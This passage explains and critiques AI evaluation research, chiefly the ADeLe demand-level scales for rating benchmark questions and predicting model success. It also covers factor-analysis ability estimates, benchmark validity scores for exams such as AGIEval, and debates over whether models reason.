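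Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted the relation between those abilities and scores on the held-out task using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, and the ability-based predictions were more accurate on all 19 tasks. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about ability that model size does not provide.

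The comparison with a rival method by Ruan and colleagues is much less clear. That method also summarises scores as a few abilities, but it does not account for errors specific to one test. Its average error was 1.47. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task about ordering events in time accounted for 70% of the gain. Comparing the methods task by task still gives no significant difference (p ≈ 0.18).

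### ADeLe: rating the questions first

Factor analysis identifies abilities from patterns in the scores, and researchers then have to work out what those abilities are. With ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), researchers define the scales first. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) defined 18 scales and rated each question's demands on every scale. José Hernández-Orallo worked on both this paper and Burnell's earlier three-factor study.

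Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long a competent person would need to answer it), which can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require a better grasp of arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

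Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes scales that run from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for each level. In one example from the preprint, the Sally–Anne test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

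To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they keep only the questions rated at least as high on that demand as on any other. They calculate the model's accuracy at each level of that demand and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The largest Llama 3.1 model got 62% of these questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike a factor score, a model's ability also does not change when other models are added to the study.

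The resulting profiles show more directly than Kearns's factors that ability does not always increase with size. Knowledge depended mostly on size, but logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to write out long chains of thought, even in one with only 7 billion parameters.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model would answer it correctly. The program for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that, given one question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time.

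AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so this result does not mean that 88% of predictions about single questions were correct. Because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicted success would have an accuracy of 71% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

The averages over all 15 models, which give more weight to the stronger ones, show how much the scales contribute:

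| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the scales are much better than asking GPT-4o how difficult a question is. On new benchmarks, which matter most for someone deciding whether to trust a model with new work, their advantage is only 0.05, and six ratings do almost as well as all 19. The third row counts against the benchmarks, because it shows that one can predict a fair amount about which questions a model will get right without knowing what abilities they require.

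A Llama model that the researchers trained to predict success from the text of the question matched the scales on familiar tasks (0.84), but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on one graphics processor, while training the program that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. The rating takes extra time, but the researchers need to do it only once for all models.

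### The verdict on AGIEval's exams

Zhou and colleagues assess benchmarks for specificity and sensitivity. A benchmark is specific if it requires only the abilities it is meant to test, so a logic test that also requires knowledge of law is not specific. A benchmark is sensitive if its questions cover a wide range of levels of those abilities. If the questions are all equally demanding, the benchmark is not sensitive and provides little information about models far above or below that level.

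Seven of the 63 tasks come from AGIEval. Zhou and colleagues sort them into four groups: the civil service exam, the LSAT, the SAT, and the GRE and GMAT. They found that the GRE and GMAT questions make low demands throughout and may be too easy. The LSAT and the civil service exam make mixed demands.

The civil service exam is the clearest case because its stated purpose is to test logical reasoning. According to the ratings, it also depends heavily on several other abilities, though not on spatial reasoning or verbal expression. A model could therefore fail a question because it misread the passage or lacked background knowledge, even if its logic was sound.

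The ADeLe Team later gave 14 benchmarks a validity score. The published scores fit this formula: the number of dimensions that a benchmark is claimed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that it is claimed to measure, does measure, or both. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. The civil service exam, the LSAT and the SAT all scored 0%.

The civil service exam's score of 0% implies that it doesn't measure logic, though it is meant to, which is hard to take literally. The LSAT's 0% is just as odd, since a large part of that exam tests reading comprehension and another part explicitly tests logic. The demands for logic and comprehension probably vary too little from question to question to count as measured. That narrow range is a real weakness, but an exam that always requires a moderate amount of logic still provides evidence about logic. The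 ratings are good evidence that these exams mix abilities, but not that they measure none of the abilities they are meant to.

The ratings themselves can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues reprint a question in the style of a civil service exam. The premises are that if a celebrity ignores a rumour, the public will believe it, and if she denies it, the rumour will spread faster. The test-taker has to choose what must be true, and the correct option, that she can't really stop the damage, follows from the premises. Yet both GPT-4o and a panel of people rated the question at level 5 for understanding other minds.

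The researchers intend level l to mean that among 10^l people, there is a 95% chance that at least one would answer correctly. At level 5, that is about three people in 100,000. Surely far more people than that could see that both of the celebrity's choices end badly, especially as the question already says how the public will react. GPT-4o answered the question correctly. Zhou and colleagues find such cases strange and accept that both sets of raters may have been wrong.

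### Can models reason, or how much?

The same model can score very differently on benchmarks that are all said to measure reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. It scored close to 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the harder half.

Demand levels reconcile these results. GSM8K's questions are at the low end of the reasoning scales. The easier OlymMATH problems are mostly around level 3, and more of the harder ones are at level 4. If a is 2 and guessing is impossible, a model with an ability of 3.5 would succeed 73% of the time at level 3 and 27% at level 4. A model with an ability of 6 would drop only from 99.8% to 98%. A sharp drop in accuracy between two sets of questions may therefore mean only that their levels lie on either side of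 the model's ability.

Demands other than reasoning can also make a benchmark hard. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, places its highest demands on knowledge, though companies often report it as a reasoning test. Its "Diamond" subset is harder than the rest but has slightly lower ratings for reasoning.

The same approach suggests a different explanation for the results in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. They gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Success collapsed as the number of discs grew, which they took as a sign that the models could not really reason. Zhou and colleagues found that adding discs mainly increases volume, while the demand for reasoning stays in the middle of the scale. Seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. A model that makes each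 move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the seven-disc puzzle 88% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time, although it reasons equally well in both.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it by experiment. The ratings alone can't separate the causes cleanly, because volume and atypicality tend to rise along with the other demands. One could test the explanation by starting models at different points in a long solution and checking whether they still choose the right next move.

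Some low scores reflect weak reasoning rather than a flawed benchmark. The six proof problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad rate 4 to 5 for reasoning, and experts marked the full solutions. All but one of the models tested scored below 20%. These low scores were good evidence that the models of the time reasoned poorly at that level.

The ADeLe Team concludes that AI can reason up to a point that differs between models. This describes the scores better than a yes or no to whether AI can reason. It will not persuade someone who suspects that models reach right answers without reasoning, because the ratings describe the question and not how the model solved it. The atypicality rating does not settle this either, because GPT-4o judges from the text how unusual a question seems and cannot check whether another model trained on it.

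### Can a model rate the questions?

Using GPT-4o to rate the questions is a weakness, particularly because GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with those that five people agreed on after discussion. Average agreement was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. Before their discussion, the five people agreed with one another slightly less (0.83).

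The comparison covered 900 ratings, or about 50 per scale, and some of the agreement was easy to reach. On spatial reasoning, GPT-4o and the people both gave a 0 to 29 of the 50 questions. Agreeing that a question about tax involves no spatial reasoning is much easier than agreeing on whether a geometry problem is at level 3 or 4.

Other checks are more reassuring. Shuffling the answer options of 200 questions barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, predictions on familiar tasks were almost as good (0.835 compared with 0.839). GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict, so its predictability can't come mainly from having rated the questions itself.

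Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail on questions where its ratings differed from people's. The average correlation was −0.06, which they interpreted as little or no link. But correlations on single scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 questions per scale, about one of the 18 correlations should fall beyond ±0.28 by chance, but five do. Positive and negative correlations cancel out in the average, so it is weaker evidence against a link than it seems.

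### Can people choose the right scales?

ADeLe's 18 scales come from people's theories of intelligence, and other researchers might have chosen different scales. Zhou and colleagues tried two existing classifications, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort tasks from recalling facts to evaluating arguments. Both reached only 0.66 on familiar tasks. Six of ADeLe's ratings reached 0.81, so its advantage is not just that it has more scales.

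However, good prediction doesn't prove that the scales match real abilities inside a model. Several scales overlap heavily. Ratings for abstraction correlate above 0.8 with those for two other scales, so the three scores may partly measure the same thing. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of scales matters less than testing how well they predict and keeping the useful ones.

### Old questions and newer models

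All 16,108 questions come from the kind of benchmark that ADeLe criticises. Rating a question does not correct a wrong answer key or remove the question from a model's training data. Some abilities also have few usable questions. There is only one at level 5 for verbal expression, and there are about 340 in total for understanding other minds. On spatial reasoning, models did not do worse as the rated demand rose, which the researchers attribute to the shortage of suitable questions.

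High abilities are also uncertain because no question is rated above level 5. The researchers assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give this assumed point half the weight when they fit each curve. An ability of 7 therefore partly reflects this assumption. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which applies the method to models released over several years but doesn't include Claude, finds mostly steady, linear progress. It warns that the missing upper levels weaken its estimates for the best models.

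In the original study, predictions were worse on new benchmarks than on new tasks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. The predictions' AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Today's leading models reason in a similar way but are far more capable, so to predict where they will fail, the researchers would need many more questions that they get wrong.
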